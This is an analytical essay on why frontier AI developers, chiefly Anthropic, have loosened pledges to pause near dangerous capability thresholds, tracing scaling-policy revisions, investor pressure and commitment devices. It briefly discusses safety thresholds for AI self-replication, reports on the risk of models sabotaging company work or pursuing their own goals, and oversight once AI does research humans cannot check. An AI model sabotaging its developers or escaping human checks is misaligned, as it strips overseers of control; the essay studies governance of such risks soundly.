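The most detailed public figures come from the registration statement that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, before its first sale of shares to the public. Kahn reported that the company had committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and that it must pay much of this sum however little computing it uses. Leases of computing chips bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Some of the money behind such leases is borrowed. Shortly before the filing, Augment Pulse, an investor newsletter, described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, not yet confirmed as closed, in which a separate company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic.

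In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly 2% of its cloud commitments. Many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its obligations.

Anthropic could probably still pay its bills during a three-month pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the filing that the company had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year. If the $475 billion fell due evenly over five years, Anthropic would owe about $24 billion for three months. It could pay that from its reserves even if it earned nothing, and a pause in research would not stop it from selling access to its existing models.

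The financial danger of a pause comes later, if customers leave for a competitor that kept working. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's warning that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on others. It might then have to repay debt early and could lose access to computing. A moderate fall in revenue could therefore lead to a much larger loss.

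### Defending an earlier decision

People sometimes consider sunk costs when deciding whether to continue. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action because they chose it.

Barry Staw demonstrated this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment with 240 business students. Each played a company's financial vice-president, deciding how to fund research and development in its two main divisions. Half chose which division would receive an initial $10 million, while the other half were told that a previous executive had chosen. All of them then saw the next five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two.

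The students who had picked a division that later did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Since students gave less to a failing division when someone else had chosen it, Staw concluded that the first group was partly trying to justify its own decision.

An experiment on students with imaginary money is weak evidence about how the boards of AI companies behave. The effect also appeared only after bad results, whereas the AI business has so far grown extremely fast. Anthropic's leaders, for example, have no commercial failure to defend, since the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, 1,300% more than a year earlier.

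AI developers might have a different kind of failure to defend if their models turned out to be unsafe. Anthropic's founders have argued for years that careful companies should build frontier AI, so evidence that they should stop could also suggest that they should not have started. If Staw's result applies here, developers in this position would invest more in the same plan, perhaps sincerely believing they were about to solve the problem. Executives who had signed the computing contracts would also have to explain to the board why the machines were idle.

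The experiment suggests that someone who did not make the original decision would judge it more fairly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the members of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust as financially disinterested, and the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support.

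### How investors reacted to talk of slowing down

On Monday 14 September 2026, the first day of trading after the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress, the Nasdaq index fell 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that companies selling AI hardware fell that morning, with Nvidia down more than 3% and an index of chipmakers down almost 6%. Shares rose in Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (the owner of Google DeepMind), which buy that hardware.

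Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell. As in the data centre example, a company that can sell its existing capacity may lose little in a slowdown, or even profit from one. Anthropic has less freedom because it has already promised to buy so much more capacity.

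Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time, so there was no direct measure of how investors valued a slowdown at either company. The closest proxy was probably SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors. Its shares fell 10%, according to *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Oil prices above $108 a barrel that day and expectations of higher interest rates may have contributed to the fall. Luria also doubted that a slowdown was coming, since no company had announced a halt to training. The price changes therefore reflect investors' fears about a vague proposal, and a real pause could have a larger effect.

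Martin thought the market reaction gave both companies a strong incentive not to slow down, even if they believed they should. He added that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a decision that hurt these companies would probably affect the whole economy. If he is right, a developer that wanted to pause might also have to resist politicians, suppliers and lenders whose plans depended on its growth.

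### Two decisions about selling shares

Sam Altman told Fortune on 11 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, this would be "an ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". This suggests he expected public shareholders to make a pause harder.

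The decision was not much of a sacrifice, though. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards delaying its flotation until 2027, after SpaceX's shares jumped and then tumbled following its flotation. Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but market conditions also gave him a reason to delay.

Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already taken its preparations as proof that Dario Amodei's concern about safety came second to his commercial aims: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." But going public can make a pause easier as well as harder. A company never has to repay the money it raises from shares, so it can survive a bad few months better than one that relies on loans. But new shareholders expect growth. Karpf noted that Anthropic had been telling investors about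 a potential market of $30 trillion, and it would struggle to reach much of that market if its models fell behind.

Those shareholders have little formal power to prevent a pause. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance their financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The trust has power over the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. But unhappy shareholders can sell, and a lower share price would make raising money and rewarding employees with stock more expensive.

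In its S-1 filing, Anthropic repeatedly warns investors about AI itself. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that Anthropic admitted its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic also told investors that it might be unable to train competitive models if it failed to direct its computing effectively. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted a warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

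Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing, like Amodei's September essay, made slowing down depend on the rest of the industry. He also concluded that recursive self-improvement was Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. If so, a pause at the threshold of recursive self-improvement would interrupt the work that shareholders had paid for. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

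Companies write risk warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the filing is an imperfect guide to what Anthropic will do. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced its 14-day wait without waiting for anyone else, and said it had postponed a training run. Its shares had recently dipped below $83 but rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, to $98.85, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

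Investors evidently did not panic about the delay, though one morning's trading is not enough to show that they liked it. They may have expected it to cost the company very little. They would find it much harder to accept a three-month halt to all research while competitors carried on.

### Why investment mostly strengthens the other pressures

In the numerical example, F is too small to determine whether a developer acting alone stops. If F rose to 4 near the threshold while G and the expected loss to a rival stayed at 2 each, the reasons to continue would total 8 and the developer would stop. If F were zero and the other two rose as in the original example, the reasons to continue would total 28 and the developer would break its pledge.

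Investment matters more through its effect on L, the loss if a rival wins. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 80. Losing a tenth of its customers cuts its profit from 20 to 18 if its costs shrink in line with its revenue, but to 10 if it has committed to pay the full 80. In the earlier example, a rise in L from 40 to 50 would add 4.5 to the expected loss to a rival, which is more than F. G is also larger because the computers are already in place.

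F matters in its own right when rivals are also willing to stop. In the assurance game, a developer that continues while its rival stops ends up only 1 worse off than if both had stopped. If F were 6 instead of 4, it would end up 1 better off, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would continue even if it were certain that the other had stopped. Each company can also read about the other's contracts and guess how tempted it will be to continue.

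If both developers can put their computers to good use during the pause, each needs less confidence that the other will stop. With F at 1.6, as when the data centre serves customers, each would need to be only 81% sure, instead of 94%.

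## How the pledges changed between 2023 and 2026

A developer can weaken a pause pledge by repealing it, adding an exception, or making the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a company has promised to pause once AI doubles the speed of its research. It could delete the promise, exempt itself as long as any competitor continues, or raise the threshold from double to triple. It could also leave the threshold alone but interpret the evidence in its own favor and conclude that its research is only 1.9 times as fast as normal.

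Anthropic, which published the first of these policies, widened an exception in 2024, openly repealed its promise to pause in February 2026 and narrowed its threshold that July. A developer that wanted to escape a pause with the smallest penalty would instead start with its own measurements, because outsiders can rarely dispute a finding based on confidential tests. An exception may attract little attention until somebody uses it, but outsiders notice a repeal at once, so a repeal probably loses a developer the most trust.

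### Anthropic's policy up to early 2026

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The closest was a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The danger seemed remote when language models were "essentially chat interfaces", as Anthropic later put it, and the company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

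Anthropic's policy required tests every three months. It also required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning when a model had only about a sixth of the effective computing power at which it might become dangerous. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, changed the tasks in its autonomy test, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and failed to design one set of tests around the safety margin. The company thought these lapses had created minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking.

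Version 2.0, from October 2024, made the policy more flexible. It doubled the interval between tests to six months. It also dropped the sixfold margin because Anthropic did not think the science was good enough to say how large a margin should be. A model that reached the replication threshold would now trigger more testing instead of stronger safeguards.

The same version set the first threshold for AI research, on the grounds that a model able to do this work could drive progress faster than anyone could evaluate it. Instead of relying on tests chosen in advance, Anthropic now had to meet a heavier burden of proof by making an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judged that case, and the board did not have to approve the tests beforehand. Models were still well short of the new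 threshold. Anthropic was measuring their autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, a small part of any research job.

Anthropic widened its exception for rivals' behavior in the same revision. The 2023 exception covered only emergencies, such as a bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the American government to regulate. No model was near the AI research threshold, so an approaching pause cannot have forced this change, though the company may have been anticipating one.

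In March 2025 Anthropic split the AI research threshold in two. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would have to set out the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, the company would have to apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to have the tests for each safety level ready by the time it developed models at the level below.

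The policy's first demanding requirement took effect in May 2025. Once a model passed the threshold for help with biological weapons, Anthropic could deploy or even store it only with ASL-3 safeguards. The company did not know whether its models had passed the threshold, but it could no longer confidently rule this out, so it activated the safeguards. Karnofsky said the safeguards required work across much of the company. Staff had to build filters into Anthropic's products, handle complaints when the filters blocked harmless requests, decide on customers' exemption requests, and make sure that other companies selling access to Claude ran the same filters.

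On 14 May Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders, and by insiders under a foreign state's control, from the threats its security had to withstand. It argued that the weapons danger came from many people getting access to a model without safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal one made little difference. So Anthropic complied with its policy when doing so was burdensome, but it had loosened the standard that same month.

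Claude Opus 4.6 came close to Anthropic's threshold for AI research capability in February 2026, but Anthropic found that it could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic acknowledged that this judgement was partly subjective, and it may have been lenient. But Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It therefore did much of what the threshold would have required without conceding that the model had reached it, and two weeks later it abolished the threshold.

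### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this language and the implication that the company would pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. The table compares the rules for AI research.

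| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, with a higher level for dramatic acceleration | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Burden of proof | Anthropic must show that a model is far enough below the threshold | Anthropic must determine that a model has reached it |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | No general duty to pause |
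| If competitors are less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt the stricter safeguards |

In the last row, Anthropic could go ahead under either policy, but Williams and Freund explained that the two policies have different starting points. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were careless. Under version 3.0, it begins with looser safeguards and tightens them only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too.

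The change in the burden of proof received less attention but could matter as much. Anthropic previously had to show that a model was below the threshold, so any doubt was a reason for more safeguards, whereas doubt is now a reason to carry on. If estimates of research speed stay as uncertain as METR's, this change could raise the measured speed-up at which Anthropic would act from about 1.4 to about 2.5. Version 3.0 does not specify how sure Anthropic must be, so the company could choose any point between those values.

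At the new threshold, Anthropic still makes several commitments regardless of what its rivals do, but it can meet all of them without pausing development. It will run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers. It will keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. It will test Claude for dangerous tendencies and publish the findings in a report reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert.

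The stricter requirements remain only as recommendations for the whole industry. Under these, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal its models, that its employees, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models had not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following them by itself.

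Anthropic hopes that publicity will now motivate it, as the prospect of a pause used to. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. The company says it will try not to lower goals simply because it has missed them. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. These reports cover models used only inside the company if those models pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model has reached the AI research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version of the report.

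Williams and Freund thought the reports and the Roadmap were improvements, and no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to withhold. They also doubted that a report admitting unacceptable risk would alarm people as much as a company stopping work.

### The reasons and the objections

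Anthropic gave three reasons, which it said mattered in combination. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they would not persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, politicians had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a research institute, which described the security needed to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in remarks reported by Semafor, that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

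Anthropic wrote in February that it had recognised in 2023 that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to implement alone. It had hoped that by the time its models needed them, the world would see the danger and governments would help. The old pledge therefore depended on a political forecast that turned out to be wrong. A pledge that said "we will pause unless governments have failed to act" would have been more accurate but sounded much weaker.

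Anthropic considered keeping the promise but defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply. It decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. Karnofsky considered the change urgent even before a pause was due, because he thought the old rules were distorting the company's plans every day. He accepted that Anthropic might someday be right to pause alone, but doubted that anyone could describe the circumstances in advance. He expected that pausing alone in the political climate of early 2026 would make the company look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

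The angriest critics were people who had been told they could rely on the scaling policy. One had questioned Anthropic's employees about an older, vaguer promise not to advance the state of the art in AI. He recalled them answering that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. A defender of the policy replied that the text had clearly stated the conditions for a pause. The critic answered that it had left out the condition that mattered most in the end, which was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea.

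In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not share them. This is accurate but only a partial defence. In February, Anthropic repealed a promise instead of using its exception, because it expected that the promise might soon force it to stop.

Other commenters pointed to financial interests. One was astonished that long discussions of the new policy had not mentioned how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain when the company sold shares to the public. A financial interest is a reason to want someone without one to check Karnofsky's arguments, though it does not refute them.

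Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but warmed to it as they studied it. They compared three options for Anthropic: keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Their approval is therefore a poor guide to what the change took away from people who had expected a pause.

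### How the threshold moved again

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. In April, version 3.1 specified that compressing two years of progress into one meant doubling the pace at which models improve, not the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said readers could have understood the earlier wording either way and called the change a clarification, but the two readings set very different thresholds. Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double overall progress. Kwa's estimate suggests that Anthropic could already have doubled researchers' productivity.

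Version 3.2, later the same month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, mainly concerned biological and chemical weapons.

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, makes the AI research threshold harder to reach. Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared its rate of progress with the rate it would expect if AI had not contributed significantly to research. To reach the threshold now, Anthropic must also find that progress is twice as fast as in its best sustained period before AI contributed significantly.

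Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, but would now gain only 5 without AI's help because new ideas had become harder to find. If AI raised that 5 back to 10, it would have doubled the pace of progress, but the threshold in version 3.4 would not apply until the gain reached 20. Anthropic explained that it wanted to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady pace might continue if other obstacles kept cancelling out AI's contribution.

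That is a sensible way to detect an explosion in capabilities. It is less suitable for deciding when AI is doing so much of the research that people can no longer check it, because that could happen even if progress is steady. The threshold also includes a separate test for models that could replace all of the company's researchers, but that is very late to start worrying about oversight.

The timing was also awkward, because METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final judgement. Fewer employees can now dispute it, because version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. In return, the company must disclose publicly, in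 general terms, when it has removed something from the published version.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind made Anthropic's argument about rivals a year before Anthropic did. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it wrote that if a model neared a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would put development or deployment on hold or take further steps, such as more precise tests. In the February 2025 version, it wrote that its response "may" involve a hold, and that its use of the recommended safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

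OpenAI still promises to halt at the Critical level, but in April 2025 it added an exception, the rival clause, which lets it lower its requirements under certain conditions. In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model at its own critical level if it could not reduce the risk. That promise covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not automated AI research.

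The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concluded that all four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they neared red lines. Its reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. In its main recommendations, however, the institute asked only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its seven reviewers share those concerns. Those views probably affect the grades more than the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions. But "weakened or voided" covers changes as different as OpenAI's conditional exception and Anthropic's repeal. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one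 of the reviewers, went further and said that companies now planned to release new systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. Version 3.0 would allow Anthropic to do that if it argued that the benefits justified the risk. Karnofsky denied that the company had decided to go ahead regardless.

### Three explanations for the changes

If time inconsistency explains this record, we would expect developers to loosen their pledges near the threshold and cite their rivals as the reason. Anthropic's repeal fits this prediction well. The company was close to its entry-level threshold and expected far more expensive safeguards to follow. It justified the change by pointing to what competitors might do, a problem it had known about since 2023.

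The earlier changes fit the theory less well. Anthropic widened its exception in 2024 and Google DeepMind softened its promise in early 2025, when automated AI research was much further away. The companies might have loosened their pledges in anticipation, but a theory that allows for loosening at any time is hard to test.

The safeguards of May 2025 are also evidence against the theory, because Anthropic applied them without being sure it had crossed the threshold that required them. But the company described the cost as reasonable, and the theory predicts that companies will honour pledges that are easy to keep. In the numerical example, a developer keeps its pledge when the reasons to continue add up to only 5.

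Anthropic's latest decision is stronger evidence against the view that pledges weaken as automated AI research approaches. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported on 30 November that the company would delay training by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay. About a month earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet its AI research threshold. It therefore became more cautious near the threshold, without waiting for its rivals. But six weeks is much less than the years of delay that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, so Anthropic may still be willing to accept short delays but not long ones.

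If the developers were mainly learning from experience, we would expect them to have tightened their policies about as readily as they loosened them. Some of Anthropic's changes were stricter and others were looser.

| Revision | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replication threshold no longer triggers safeguards; wider exception; less frequent tests | New AI research threshold; heavier burden of proof |
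| March 2025 | No duty to prepare the next level's tests early | More detail on the safeguards required |
| May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| February 2026 | No general duty to pause; entry-level threshold abolished; lighter burden of proof | Risk Reports cover some internal models; outside review in some cases |
| April 2026 | None clearly | Trust can request outside reviews |
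| July 2026 | AI research threshold harder to reach; fewer staff see full reports | Public notice of redactions |

Since 2025, the changes that made Anthropic's pledges stricter have mostly required it to publish something or let someone review it, while the changes that loosened them have mostly left fewer situations in which it would have to stop or add expensive protection. Anthropic made its most demanding addition, the AI research threshold, in October 2024, when its models were nowhere near that threshold.

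If a company changed its pledges only because it was learning, it should sometimes have found that a burdensome safeguard was more necessary than it had thought. Karnofsky would probably reply that the company was learning about burdens as well as risks. He wanted the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain", and a company that applied this rule honestly would also tend to drop its most burdensome promises. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell whether a company was applying the rule or giving in to temptation.

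Even so, some of the learning was real, and the difficulty of showing that a model is dangerous was not invented to avoid a pause. More than nine months after Anthropic activated the safeguards of May 2025, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that its models were dangerous.

Insincerity is the easiest of the three explanations to test, because a developer that never meant its promises should never have gone to any trouble to keep them. The safeguards of May 2025 and the Roadmap both count against it. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to build an internal system at least as good at defeating its own safeguards as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, though it had only moderate confidence of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early.

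A clever developer that planned to break its pledge would also keep its easier promises, to protect its reputation until the harder one came due. In the numerical example, a developer that always meant to break its pledge ends up with 22, so it could give up almost that much by complying earlier and still gain from having made the pledge. The evidence from 2025 therefore rules out only a dishonest developer that didn't protect its reputation in this way.

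The way Anthropic dropped its promise is better evidence of sincerity. A developer that wanted to keep the pledge's benefits could have left it in place and kept finding that its models had not reached the threshold. Anthropic gave up some of its supporters' trust before it had to. It also seems to want much the same rule back, if it applies to everyone. In November Amodei called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improved to match. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company had added a related plan to its Roadmap in October, for a policy framework on the pace of AI research.

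Time inconsistency seems to best explain the direction of Anthropic's changes, while what the company learned explains much of their detail. It found that its tests were vaguer and its safeguards harder to build than it had hoped. It could have responded by pausing earlier as a precaution, but it removed the duty to pause instead.

### What became of corporate climate targets

Four AI developers are too few to show how often companies abandon promises that are due years later, but climate targets provide a much larger sample. In the *Nature Climate Change* study *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced 1,041 companies that had set themselves targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They found that 633 companies met their targets and 88 missed them. The other 320 dropped theirs, meaning the targets disappeared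 from the companies' disclosures without a reported outcome.

The companies benefited early, when announcing a target brought them more favourable press coverage and better environmental ratings. Missing the target brought almost no penalty, since the researchers found no significant reaction from investors, the press or the ratings agencies. In the numerical example's terms, the companies benefited from being believed, and K was close to zero.

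Yet three in five companies still met their targets, so a promise without a penalty is not necessarily worthless. Many of the targets were probably easy to meet. A company can choose a figure it already expects to reach, and the pandemic cut many companies' activity, and so their emissions, in the year the targets fell due.

A pause pledge is harder to keep than an emissions target. Emissions targets have a fixed date and a number, whereas an AI developer decides for itself whether it has reached its threshold. A manufacturer that cuts its emissions also rarely risks losing its whole market to a competitor that does not, and the cost of meeting the target need not jump just before the deadline. The success rate of about 60% is therefore probably too optimistic for pause pledges. However, AI developers get more scrutiny than most companies with emissions targets did. Critics were arguing with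 Karnofsky about version 3.0 soon after it appeared, so K is probably larger for Anthropic than for a manufacturer that quietly dropped its target.

The climate targets may be a better guide to how AI pledges will fail than to how often. For every company that openly missed its climate target, between three and four dropped theirs. An AI developer can also change or withdraw its pledge before it falls due, so people waiting to see whether a developer breaks its pledge at the threshold may be watching for the less likely kind of failure.

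## Ways to make a pledge harder to abandon

A developer that expects to be tempted to break its pledge when it reaches the threshold can adopt a commitment device while it still wants to keep it. The device has to guard against both openly breaking the pledge and quietly rewriting it before the pause is required.

In the numerical example, the developer would keep its pledge near the threshold if K, the penalty for breaking it, rose from 3 to at least 20. If K stayed at 3, the expected loss to a rival, q·L, would have to fall from 18 to 1. Most devices would do a little of both. With the other figures unchanged, the developer stops if:

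K ≥ 2 + 40q

| Added chance that a rival wins because of the pause (q) | Expected loss to a rival (q·L) | Smallest K that holds the pledge |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 45% | 18 | 20 |
| 20% | 8 | 10 |
| 10% | 4 | 6 |
| 2.5% | 1 | 3 |

If the developer can cancel a device more cheaply than it can break the pledge, the cost of cancelling is the K that matters.

### Whether the law holds a developer to its own framework

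Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from 1 January 2027. A developer that ignored a pause pledge in such a framework could therefore face a fine.

But both laws let the developer rewrite the framework. Under SB 53, the developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's act has similar rules. Neither law requires outside approval for a change or forbids weakening the framework. While SB 53 was in force, Anthropic repealed its promise to pause and published the kind of justification the law requires.

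A pledge may also appear only in a document that the law doesn't cover. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so a promise made only in that policy may have no force under the statute.

The fines are also small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows the same for a first violation. Anthropic took in that much every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. In the earlier data centre example, where $300 million equals 4 units, a $1 million fine would add about 0.01 to K.

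SB 53 probably does more to deter false reporting than to stop developers from openly weakening their pledges. It forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who knew that AI had doubled the company's research speed would take a legal risk by publicly denying it to avoid a pause, but not by openly changing the threshold from double to triple.

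Legislators could require developers to publish any weakening of their frameworks six months before it takes effect. This would prevent a developer from rewriting its pledge in the same week it was due to pause, but one that anticipated the problem could still make the change early enough. Anthropic's leaders were thinking up to two years ahead when they revised their policy.

### Giving the decision to somebody else

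Governments face a similar problem in monetary policy. Once workers and employers have agreed on wages for the year, a government can create more inflation than they expected, which makes labour cheaper and raises employment for a while. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. He also found that the banker should still give some weight to employment, because one who cared only about inflation would do too little to protect jobs when, for example, the price of oil suddenly rose.

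The equivalent for an AI developer is a board or trust that cares more about a disaster, or less about the company's fortunes, than the executives do. It would have a higher s, the share of the harm that the decision-maker counts, or give less weight to the reasons for continuing. In the example, a trustee who counted all the harm but cared as much as the executives about the company would favor stopping by 33 to 32. If the trustee cared half as much about the company, including the penalty it would pay, the totals would be 31.5 for stopping and 16 for continuing.

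Rogoff's solution is less reliable here than in central banking, because a banker who hates inflation will choose less of it, while a trustee who fears a disaster may still vote to continue if the nearest rival seems careless. Suppose the trustee who counts all the harm thinks a disaster of 200 is 10 percentage points more likely if the rival wins. Pausing makes the rival 45 points more likely to win, so it adds 9 to the expected harm. The comparison now favors continuing, by 41 to 33. The company would have to choose trustees for their views about its competitors as well as for their caution.

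Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to this arrangement, but it has no general power to order a pause, and the founders could overrule it with the employees' support. OpenAI's history shows how quickly such an arrangement can fail. On 17 November 2023 the board of its controlling nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board. The dispute was not about a pause, but employees who own shares would have at least as much reason to resist one.

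### Money the developer would lose

A developer could deposit money or shares with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its pledge. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this kind of commitment "tying hands", where the cost arises only if the promise is broken. The paper is about how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the same reasoning applies to a company. The deposit would have to raise K by 17 units, which is $1.275 billion at the data centre example's rate of $75 million a unit.

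The required sum also grows as AI improves. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because a sum that seems enormous today may be trivial to someone who later has much more powerful AI. An untrustworthy actor could agree to the penalty, behave well while it was weak, then break the pledge and pay. In the example, if the gain from continuing rose from 10 to 20, K would have to reach 30. A deposit of the company's own shares would keep more of its deterrent effect than cash, because the shares would become more valuable as investors expected more from its AI.

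The deposit's effect also depends on who would receive the money. Suppose continuing is worth 20 more to the developer than stopping, but the developer would forfeit 25 by continuing. It would then rather stop. But it could offer the recipient 10 to cancel the deal, and then continue. The developer would end up 10 better off than if it had stopped, and the recipient would have 10 instead of nothing. The deposit therefore works only if the person who controls it has no power to settle, or would refuse on principle.

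Contract law also limits how large the deposit can be. American courts generally will not enforce a payment for breach that far exceeds a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, and a deposit large enough to deter the developer might well do so. Lawyers could probably reduce this risk by having the company transfer the shares in advance and get them back only if it keeps its word. No frontier developer appears to have tried this.

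### Promises that begin when rivals sign

A pledge that takes effect only once competitors have signed the same one can lower q instead of raising the penalty, K. If every serious rival signed and complied, q might fall to nearly zero, and the existing penalty of 3 would be enough. If one rival stayed out and kept q at 10%, the signatories would need a penalty of 6.

The choice of who must sign a pledge before it takes effect matters a great deal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, could not enter into force until 44 named states ratified it, and decades later several still had not. A pause that required every frontier developer in America and China to sign could be held up in the same way. A pause that required only three American companies to sign might start quickly but leave q too high.

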